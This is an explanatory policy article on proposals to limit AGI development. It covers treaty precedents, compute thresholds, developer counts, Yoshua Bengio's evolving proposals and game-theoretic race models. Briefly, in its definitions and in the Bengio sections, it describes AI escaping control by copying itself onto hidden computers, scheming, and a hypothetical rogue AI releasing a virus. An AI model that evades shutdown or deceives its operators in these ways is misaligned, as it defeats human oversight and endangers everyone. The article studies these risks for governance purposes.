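# Proposals for a non-proliferation regime for artificial general intelligence

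## What would it mean to stop AGI from spreading?

A non-proliferation regime for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a set of international rules, enforced by inspectors and penalties, limiting who may build AI as capable as people. The idea comes from arms control, where the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits who may hold nuclear weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons altogether. No such regime exists for AI, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. The proposals differ on how much to stop, whom to stop, and how capable an AI must be before the rules apply.

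### The basic terms

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. A firm could use the same AGI for bookkeeping and contract law, and expect work about as good as that of competent staff. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. An ASI would do much better than the best human teams at drug design, codebreaking, or military planning. Several draft treaties would ban ASI without restricting AGI.

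There is no agreed test for when AI becomes AGI or superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher (2025) compares the current course of AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. He concludes that the driver should brake before the edge comes into view.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into making a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Treaty drafters like the measure because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because compute comes from physical chips that an inspector can find and count. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Kimi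 K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores far higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index of general capability (148 against 126), but it took roughly a quarter of the compute, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would not have blocked it.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They would fit on one ordinary hard drive. K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, but most people who do can't run it. Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more AI accelerators, and even the leaner published option needs eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

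Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its operators do not know about and keep running after they switch off the original. Scholefield and colleagues include self-copying in a list of worrying capabilities taken from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, along with scheming and skill at AI development. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

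### Freezing, cutting, banning and pausing

People who write about AI treaties borrow from several kinds of arms agreement at once. Scher describes the main precedents. Washington and Moscow cut their existing arsenals under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, an example of arms reduction. The AI counterpart would be something like taking a data centre out of service. The NPT, a non-proliferation agreement, let the nuclear states keep their weapons, aimed to stop other states from getting any, and offered nuclear power in return. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are complete bans that forbid everyone to develop or stockpile these weapons. A pause stops work for a period, or until some condition holds, without committing anyone to giving it up for good.

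The term "non-proliferation" fits AGI slightly awkwardly because it assumes that someone already has the technology. If nobody has AGI yet, a rule that keeps it from spreading to anyone is a ban, and a rule that lets someone have it must name the holder before the first AGI exists. The NPT was negotiated after several states had tested nuclear weapons, so it could identify the holders by their tests.

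Bans and pauses also overlap in practice. Scher introduces his draft as a treaty both to pause AI development and to stop superintelligence. Another proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, from Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" line until adequate safety and control mechanisms are available. That prohibition would be a pause if the mechanisms arrived in five years, but a ban if they never did.

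### Three aims with one name

Scholefield and colleagues distinguish malicious use of AI (fake content, cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons) from malfunction, which includes loss of control. They add that competition between states could lead governments to neglect safety, and could lead to war if one state struck first because it believed a rival's AGI would soon leave it defenceless. The aims called "non-proliferation" address some of these dangers much better than others.

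The most sweeping option is prohibition, under which nobody builds AGI, or nobody builds ASI. It mainly aims to prevent loss of control. Scher's premise is that a superintelligence anywhere on Earth would threaten everyone, including its builders, no matter who built it. A prohibition that held would also remove the prize that rivals might fight over and prevent misuse of the banned systems. It would do little about the misuse of weaker systems, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, has an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

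A more permissive aim is to confine AGI to a few approved projects, perhaps a single international laboratory. Proponents hope that a few closely watched projects would be more careful than many competing ones, though they could still lose control of the AGI they build. The effect on rivalry depends almost entirely on who gets approved. A laboratory run jointly by the United States and China would remove much of the reason to race, whereas approving only American companies would give China a new reason to race. The risk of misuse would depend on how well the approved projects guarded their model weights and screened their customers.

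Another approach is denial, which means keeping AGI from terrorists and rogue states. This is close to what most people mean by nuclear non-proliferation, and it is aimed at misuse. It lets the leading developers continue their work, so it does nothing about loss of control in their own laboratories. It might keep some smaller states out of a future conflict, but it does not ease the rivalry between the large ones, and a government that sees denial as a way to stay ahead may well intensify that rivalry.

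So two people can both favour AGI non-proliferation while one wants OpenAI's research stopped and the other wants OpenAI to win.

A single draft treaty can also combine these aims. Tolga Bilge's proposal, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for one joint laboratory and forbid anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is just under that upper limit. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, may have used twenty times as much compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Epoch labels speculative.

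### Who is building now

Counts published since June 2026 put the number of contenders anywhere from two to dozens. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the frontier a two-horse race and puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models level on Epoch's index. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds Google and contrasts the three with dozens of Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers with very large computing fleets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine "leading" companies, and the Spanish newspaper El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio* (2026) lists thirteen: six American, six Chinese and one from the European Union.

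Most of the difference lies in where each author draws the line, but the top group also depends on the measure used. On Arena, a site where users vote blind on models' answers, Google, Meta and Anthropic held all ten top places in the general ranking in the week of 23–29 November, and OpenAI held none, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In that week's ranking for front-end programming, OpenAI held four of the top ten places, Alibaba one and Meta none. These votes record what users like, which only loosely measures what a model can do.

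The table below gives a generous list by country. The middle column lists Epoch's five, plus developers whose models ranked in a top ten or within about eight months of the leaders in recent tests.

| Country | At or near the frontier, late 2026 | Others with their own model families |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (the former xAI), Amazon | Nvidia, Thinking Machines |
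| China | Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan, Meituan |
| France | | Mistral |

That makes twenty-four names, and Gul offers the Chinese ones as only a sample. The most surprising is Meituan, a food delivery company. In June 2026 it released LongCat 2.0, a model trained without Nvidia hardware, and by the end of the month LongCat was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A list of AGI projects drawn up a year earlier would probably have left Meituan out.

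### How far behind the open models are

For a non-proliferation regime, the lag of open-weight models is roughly the time between one company reaching a capability and everyone else being able to download it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open model's score and finding the day a public proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

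Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data up to 1 September, though it campaigns for open models and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, as Tom's Hardware notes. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills alone, which matter a good deal to anyone worried about misuse.

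These estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are.

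The gap seems to fluctuate between about two and ten months, depending on the test and the date, although many say it is closing fast and NDTV quotes one executive who expects it to vanish soon. The AI Security Institute's estimate has fallen from six to ten months for most of 2025, but Epoch's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In Raschka's series, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind this November. All of these figures compare only released models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

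### What counts as a project

An AGI project usually means a company, state or consortium that is trying to build AGI with its own frontier training runs. Each part of that definition makes AGI projects hard to count.

AI companies do not have clear boundaries. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of Google's computing power because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. SpaceX, for example, has its own frontier laboratory and now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A regulator could correctly classify Amazon as a supplier to Anthropic's project or as a project in its own right.

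States are easier to count, and treaties bind states. Counted this way, the field is the United States and China, with France well behind. The United States may even be alone at the frontier, with China following closely. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. But unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own, AI is built mostly by private companies, so counting countries leaves out the competition among half a dozen American firms, each with its own reasons to hurry.

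Most proposals avoid both units and regulate training runs above a compute threshold. Runs are at least definite events, but there could be a great many of them. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with computing power equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of runs on GPT-4's scale at the same time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, by Epoch's median estimate, and the five American laboratories had about six million between them. They do not use all of that for training. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final runs that produce a finished model.

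The word "trying" still needs a definition. Gul writes that American companies make moonshot attempts at AGI while China cares more about practical applications and spreading them through its economy. China may have only a handful of AGI projects if intention is the test, but it has many more if capability is. Inspectors can measure chips and test models, but they can't measure a company's aims. A company that trains a strong model to run its food-delivery business would be covered by a rule about compute but not by a rule about aims.

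## What has Yoshua Bengio called for?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is one of the most prominent people asking governments to limit who may build AGI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, from which Scholefield and colleagues took their list of worrying capabilities.

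Since 2023, Bengio has proposed a ban on some AI systems, licences for others, a worldwide treaty, and a network of publicly funded laboratories. The word "non-proliferation" does not appear in his main policy texts: his two 2023 statements to the US Senate, his *Journal of Democracy* essay of that year, and his 2024 paper on AGI and national security. Much of what he asks for would still restrict who builds AGI, but some of it would add new builders.

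### A ban, then licences

Bengio paid little attention to the risk of losing control of AI until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had known the arguments for more than a decade, but he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. In March 2023, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI.

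In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio suggested banning AI systems more capable than GPT-4 if they have autonomy and agency, meaning that they pursue goals and act without a human checking each step. He argued that once a recipe for a rogue AI (his term for an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm) is widely available, one or a few genocidal people could build one. He thought rival governments would have a reason to sign a treaty because a rogue AI would threaten everyone, whatever their nationality. He compared this with the fear of nuclear war, which probably led Washington and Moscow to negotiate.

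That would have been a prohibition, because it made no exception for any country or company. Today it would outlaw much of the industry's work, since even open-weight models have surpassed GPT-4 and the leading companies are all building agents.

In the same post, Bengio rejected enforcement by a global dictatorship that watches every citizen. He also doubted that it would work, since such a government would care more about keeping power than about preventing AI disasters.

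A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio argued that not everyone should be free to build and use superhuman AI, just as not everyone is free to do so with nuclear technology, guns and planes. The restriction would cover only systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Ideally, neutral international organisations would develop the most powerful models, in a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would watch for secret projects in other states and punish them. This is close to nuclear non-proliferation, except that no country would keep a superhuman AI of its own.

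The FAQ also includes a rough formula for the risk if governments do nothing:

risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Here A means that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. B means that someone deliberately directs such an AI to cause a catastrophe, C that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defences hold. If A and D each had a 50% chance, and B and C each had a 20% chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 9%.

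Bengio adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That is about right if misuse is rare. If a million people had access and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be roughly 10%. With a thousand people, it would be 0.01%. But this is an argument for keeping dangerous AI away from the general public. There are only about two dozen developers, so limiting their number could not produce a reduction that large, and the argument does not settle whether ten AGI projects would be safer than twenty.

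By July 2023, Bengio had turned the idea of restricted access into specific rules. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a Senate subcommittee that governments can influence who has access to powerful AI, how well its behaviour matches its operators' intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. He compared access to flying a passenger jet or holding a security clearance, which are restricted to a few skilled and trustworthy people. Under his proposal, companies and individuals would need licences to work with highly capable systems and would have to register models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Only licence holders could have the source code and weights of the most advanced models.

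Bengio also wanted a worldwide treaty, with a UN agency similar to the IAEA to standardise access permissions, and commercial barriers to press countries to comply. In comments to a US advisory committee the same year, he suggested offering countries in the Global South a share of AI's benefits as a reason to sign.

Bengio (2023) submitted *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* to a Senate forum that December. He wanted AI companies to have to show that a model that could be catastrophic is safe before they fully train or deploy it, just as drug companies must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. He also argued that governments must know where the most advanced models and the hardware needed to train them are located, as they do with uranium. Publishing a model's weights would make this impossible, because copies would end up on too many machines to track, so he wanted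 a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether to release the weights.

Even unpublished models would be harder to track than uranium, because a thief can copy weights but not uranium. The December statement also includes his toughest enforcement idea, excluding from the AI supply chain countries that refuse to sign. He wrote only that this should "maybe" happen, and did not specify which supplies he meant.

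### Two conditions for a treaty

By 2024 Bengio's case for a treaty depended on rival states having a common interest in it and a way to verify each other's compliance. He had argued for the common interest in May 2023, when he wrote that a rogue AI would threaten every country.

Bengio later emphasized the need for verification. In *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, a talk to European researchers in June 2024, Bengio (2024) warned that international cooperation "won't work without compliance verifiability". In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper the Aspen Institute published that October, Bengio (2024) added that states might never sign an AGI treaty without verification. He wrote that no reliable verification method existed at the time, though he had hopes for controls built into AI chips.

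In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a blog post from July 2024, Bengio explains why he thinks agreement is worth so much effort. If every country and company followed the same rules perfectly, humanity could avoid any experiment that risked creating an uncontrolled AGI, and would not strictly need to know how to control one. But he also points out that treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, and that nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

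The common interest may be harder to secure than the inspections. A government that fears losing the race more than it fears a rogue AI has little reason to sign, even if the inspections would be perfect. In the October paper, Bengio warned that some leaders will be tempted to use ASI to gain power and may justify it by the fear that an adversary will do so first. He replied that racing makes other dangers worse, including loss of control, and that everyone could lose this race. That may well be true, but it will persuade only governments that already take loss of control seriously.

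### Several laboratories instead of one

In July 2023, Bengio recommended licensing requirements and limits on open-source distribution to the Senate. He was already uneasy, and wanted a substantial fraction of the licence holders to be obliged to spread the benefits. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, his September essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned that such rules might leave only a few laboratories allowed to work with the most dangerous systems, and that the people who control those laboratories could hold far too much power.

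In the essay, Bengio proposed that a group of democracies fund several non-profit laboratories in different countries, each independent of its government. Their single mission would be to build safe AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI. They would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else, so that bad actors or a rogue AI could not study the defences and find ways around them. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. It would also work with a global body that includes non-democratic countries. Bengio wanted a link to an institution such as the United Nations so that a few rich countries would not end up with all the power.

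Bengio doesn't trust companies with this job because investors push for market share, which gives companies reasons to hoard discoveries and cut corners on safety. He notes that an AI that can't act autonomously would be safer but have far fewer commercial uses. He doesn't want governments in direct control either, since they might use the technology against other countries or their own political opponents.

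Bengio calls a single laboratory a single point of failure, and he gives several reasons for having more than one. Different teams would try different approaches and could build on one another's results. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI of comparable strength. And if one laboratory created a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, the rogue would face several good AIs at least as capable as itself. With a single leading laboratory, it might face no serious opponent.

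Bengio expanded the idea over the following year. In October 2023, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), an interview with a headline calling for a "humanity defense organization". In his second Senate statement, that December, he described the laboratories as frontier laboratories that might have AGIs of their own, with boards that could include civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries. In the Aspen paper, he proposed similar laboratories as an answer to who should develop AGI and ASI.

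That paper offers CERN as a model of an organisation at arm's length from government, and describes both CERN and the IAEA as non-governmental. In fact, member states govern both. They are still useful precedents for international cooperation, but weaker evidence that a laboratory can stay independent of the states that fund it.

### Whether the network resolves the tension

Bengio wants few enough AGI developers to supervise closely, but enough that no single one can dominate. The network of laboratories is a reasonable way to prevent such dominance. A president who wanted to misuse AGI could seize the laboratory in their own country, but not the laboratories abroad, which would have comparable systems. A single international laboratory would lack this protection, because the country hosting it could seize it.

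The protection is weaker for people outside the group. Beijing would still see a network spread across a few liberal democracies as a rival bloc, especially since Bengio expects the laboratories to work closely with member countries' national security agencies. China might respond by building its own network, and the rule against seeking dominance would reassure it only if it could check that the laboratories were complying.

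The network protects less well against loss of control, because every new laboratory is another place where an accident could happen. If each had a 2% chance of producing a rogue AI, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one of five laboratories would produce one. The other four would then have to defeat the rogue about four times in five to bring the risk down to that of a single laboratory.

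The other laboratories' AIs might fail to stop a rogue one. The laboratories would share their methods, so a flaw that made one AI go rogue could easily be present in the others. Equal ability also doesn't guarantee a successful defence, because some attacks are much easier to launch than to stop. In the Aspen paper, Bengio himself imagines a rogue AI that uses a new virus to kill off humanity. Several well-behaved AIs of the same strength might identify such a virus quickly and still be unable to get a vaccine to billions of people in time.

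The network also conflicts with Bengio's own rule on proving safety. He says that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that is reliably safe. If governments required proof of safety before a potentially catastrophic model could be fully trained, they would stop the network's laboratories as well as OpenAI and Moonshot. If they exempted the laboratories, they would let public institutions take a risk forbidden to companies. Bengio partly accepts this. In his December 2023 statement he warned that, without further progress on control, the effort to build defensive AI must not set off a race and create the danger it was supposed to prevent. So the network probably has to wait for much better safety techniques, and someone elsewhere could build a rogue AI in the meantime.

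The network also would not reduce the number of developers by itself. Its five new laboratories would add to the two dozen or so existing developers unless governments closed some of those or took them over. Bengio wrote in the Aspen paper that frontier development, then entirely private, would need to shift towards public goals. He thought outright nationalisation unlikely and mentioned partnerships under a secure government umbrella, with companies free to sell safe spin-offs. He did not explain how governments would persuade the companies to accept this.

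### More builders and a simpler treaty

Since late 2025, Bengio has put more weight on spreading power and less on restricting access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, urges middle-sized economies to pool their computing power, data and researchers to build competitive frontier models together. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It argues that other countries must either depend on American and Chinese models or use less AI and fall behind.

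Like the 2023 network, this blueprint is multinational, but its aims are different. The network's laboratories had one defensive mission, and Bengio wanted them free of national economic interests. The blueprint is partly about sovereignty and markets, and it cites the aircraft maker Airbus as a precedent alongside CERN. If it succeeded, it would add at least one frontier developer.

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, could eventually become another builder of frontier AI. It is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which he would train to judge what is probably true instead of imitating or pleasing people. He believes that such a system would have no hidden goals and that he can extend the design to agents. According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million and would need billions for a frontier-scale model. Bengio would presumably answer that adding a safe builder is different from adding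 another unsafe one. But critics doubt that the approach is as sound in practice as he believes, or that it will be ready in time.

Bengio's optimism about Scientist AI has changed which danger worries him most. His December essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), lists three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. A few months later he told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control, because he now sees a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control. This makes the case for having several builders stronger than it was in 2023, since that arrangement helps far more against dictatorship than against accidents.

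He also described to Wiblin what he called the simplest form of treaty, in which countries that develop advanced AI would agree to do it safely, to share the benefits, and not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. A group of democracies could start, and he would ideally like the whole world to join eventually. Unlike the NPT, this treaty would not specify which countries may build the technology, so any signatory could open an AGI laboratory if it was safe. The treaty would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to prove that a country was using its AI to dominate another economically.

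Bengio came closer to calling for non-proliferation at a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026. According to the interview summary in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) on CEOInterviews.AI, he argued that the United States and China share an interest in keeping third parties from turning AI into a weapon, and that they should reach an agreement as they have on nuclear weapons. This deal is easier to imagine than his earlier ones because neither country would have to give up its own AI. But like any policy of denial, it would not prevent an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory.

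A peaceful European or Canadian frontier project could also clash with the blueprint. Bengio is worried about weapons, and such a project would not be one. But a model that is good at biology or hacking can be used for attack as well as defence, and Washington and Beijing might well decide that it is safest to allow no more frontier projects.

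## Does each additional AGI project raise the risk of catastrophe?

The case for limiting the number of AGI projects rests on three claims, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others. The first is that each project is another chance for something to go wrong. The second is that competition makes every project less careful. The third is that if anyone may build AGI, whoever is least worried about it decides in practice whether to go ahead.

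### More chances to fail

Suppose that each project has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that the projects fail independently of one another. The chance that all n projects stay safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the risk is 5% with one project, 22.6% with five, and 40.1% with ten. Each additional project adds slightly less risk than the one before. The sixth adds 3.9 percentage points and the eleventh adds 3.0.

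The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate of p. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that projects fail independently. If every project used the same training method and failed only when that method had a hidden flaw, they would all fail or all succeed, and the total risk would stay at 5% no matter how many there were. Real projects probably fall in between. If half of each project's 5% came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total risk from five projects would be about 14%.

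Uncertainty about how hard AGI is to control has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that control is easy and no project ever fails, and a 10% chance that it is hard and each project fails half the time. The risk is 5% with one project and 9.7% with five. Even a thousand projects could not raise it above 10%, because none of them would fail if control is easy. So if the main unknown is how hard control is, a tenth project adds less risk than the simple formula implies.

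The formula also counts projects, when perhaps it should count AI systems. A laboratory that trains ten AGIs may be taking the risk ten times. If five companies merged and kept training as many new models as before, there would be just as many chances of failure. The merger would reduce the risk only if the combined laboratory trained fewer dangerous models or tested each one more carefully.

### The race model

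Competition could also raise p. If rivalry raised the risk from each of five projects from 5% to 8%, the total risk would rise from 22.6% to 34.1%, assuming the projects failed independently. Even if all five always failed together, the total would be 8%, compared with 5% for a single project without rivals.

The Manhattan Project is a well-known precedent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations. The project team showed that this was improbable, but some worry lasted until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb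 had he known the Germans would fail.

AI companies may face a similar choice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk can lose ground to firms that put speed first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this worry in a model that later authors still build on. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

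A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. The maximum μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

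The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, its AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but that costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

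s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if μ is at least e × n. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the one that builds the AI, so its own recklessness costs it less in expectation. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams will both choose complete safety. A third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%, and five teams bring it to 60%.

An extra team does not always raise the risk, however. If skill matters enough, or enmity is low enough, every team in this simplest case chooses complete safety, and adding another does not change the risk. An extra team can even lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take risks that strong ones don't need to, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

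The table below shows the risk of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for a bitter race that a team can win by being reckless and for a milder race decided mostly by skill.

| What each team knows | Bitter race (μ = 2, e = 1), 2 teams | Bitter race, 5 teams | Milder race (μ = 5, e = 0.5), 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
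| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so extra teams add no separate chances of failure. They raise the risk only because teams influence one another's behaviour.

### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

The table also shows the model's most surprising result, that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its precautions according to its lead over the runner-up, Δ, choosing s = Δ/e. A team with a big lead can therefore be careful, but a team that knows a rival is just behind will drop nearly all its precautions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot react to a close race like this.

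If this held in practice, it would be a serious problem for a treaty, because inspectors who reported each country's progress could make a close race more dangerous. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, an early proposal for an AGI treaty, reply that the problem arises only if nations seek dominance, and propose that all countries build a single AGI together in the open. Their reply is fair, but a treaty also has to work between countries that do want to dominate.

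Emery-Xu and colleagues give a better answer with a model of two states that allows for luck, so a small lead only improves a state's odds. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. In the newer model, publishing capabilities leads states to cut back on safety if they learn that they are close, but eases the pressure to race if they learn that they are far apart. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are close to decisive. AI development involves a good deal of luck, so the 2013 model's warning is weaker than it looks.

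They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. The more the loser's precautions count, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side relies on the other to be careful. Taking the loser's safety into account probably fits AGI better, since a company that comes second can still lose control of its system.

### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to work out how an extra laboratory affects the risk of catastrophe. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them.

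A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. With N laboratories, the minimum reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. N multiplies r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The other term is the gain from beating rivals. With Gan's numbers, the minimum is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, and 10.6% for four. It would be only 0.25% for a single laboratory, or for several laboratories under a common rule.

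In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes here that extra laboratories add danger only by changing the pace, so the increase comes from racing alone. The probability stops rising at four because the laboratories are already putting as much as they can into capability research. In another version, each new laboratory brings its own danger. Each one may then slow down a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

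These percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at the speed in that example. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the levels. Removing one of the three laboratories cuts the risk from 75% to 53%. Raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts it to 54%. A common speed limit that delays all three by no more than a year cuts it to 47%, and one with no cap on the delay cuts it to 6%.

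Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the same pace as under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Even a short delay before publication would bring part of the race back, and Gan's model leaves out terrorists and foreign rivals, who would get the findings too. Bengio, by contrast, wants laboratories to keep much of their work secret.

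Competing developers do not race in every model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology is more advanced than safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

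The two models differ partly because Gan's laboratories choose one pace for the whole period, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, which is an argument for inspection, contrary to the 2013 result.

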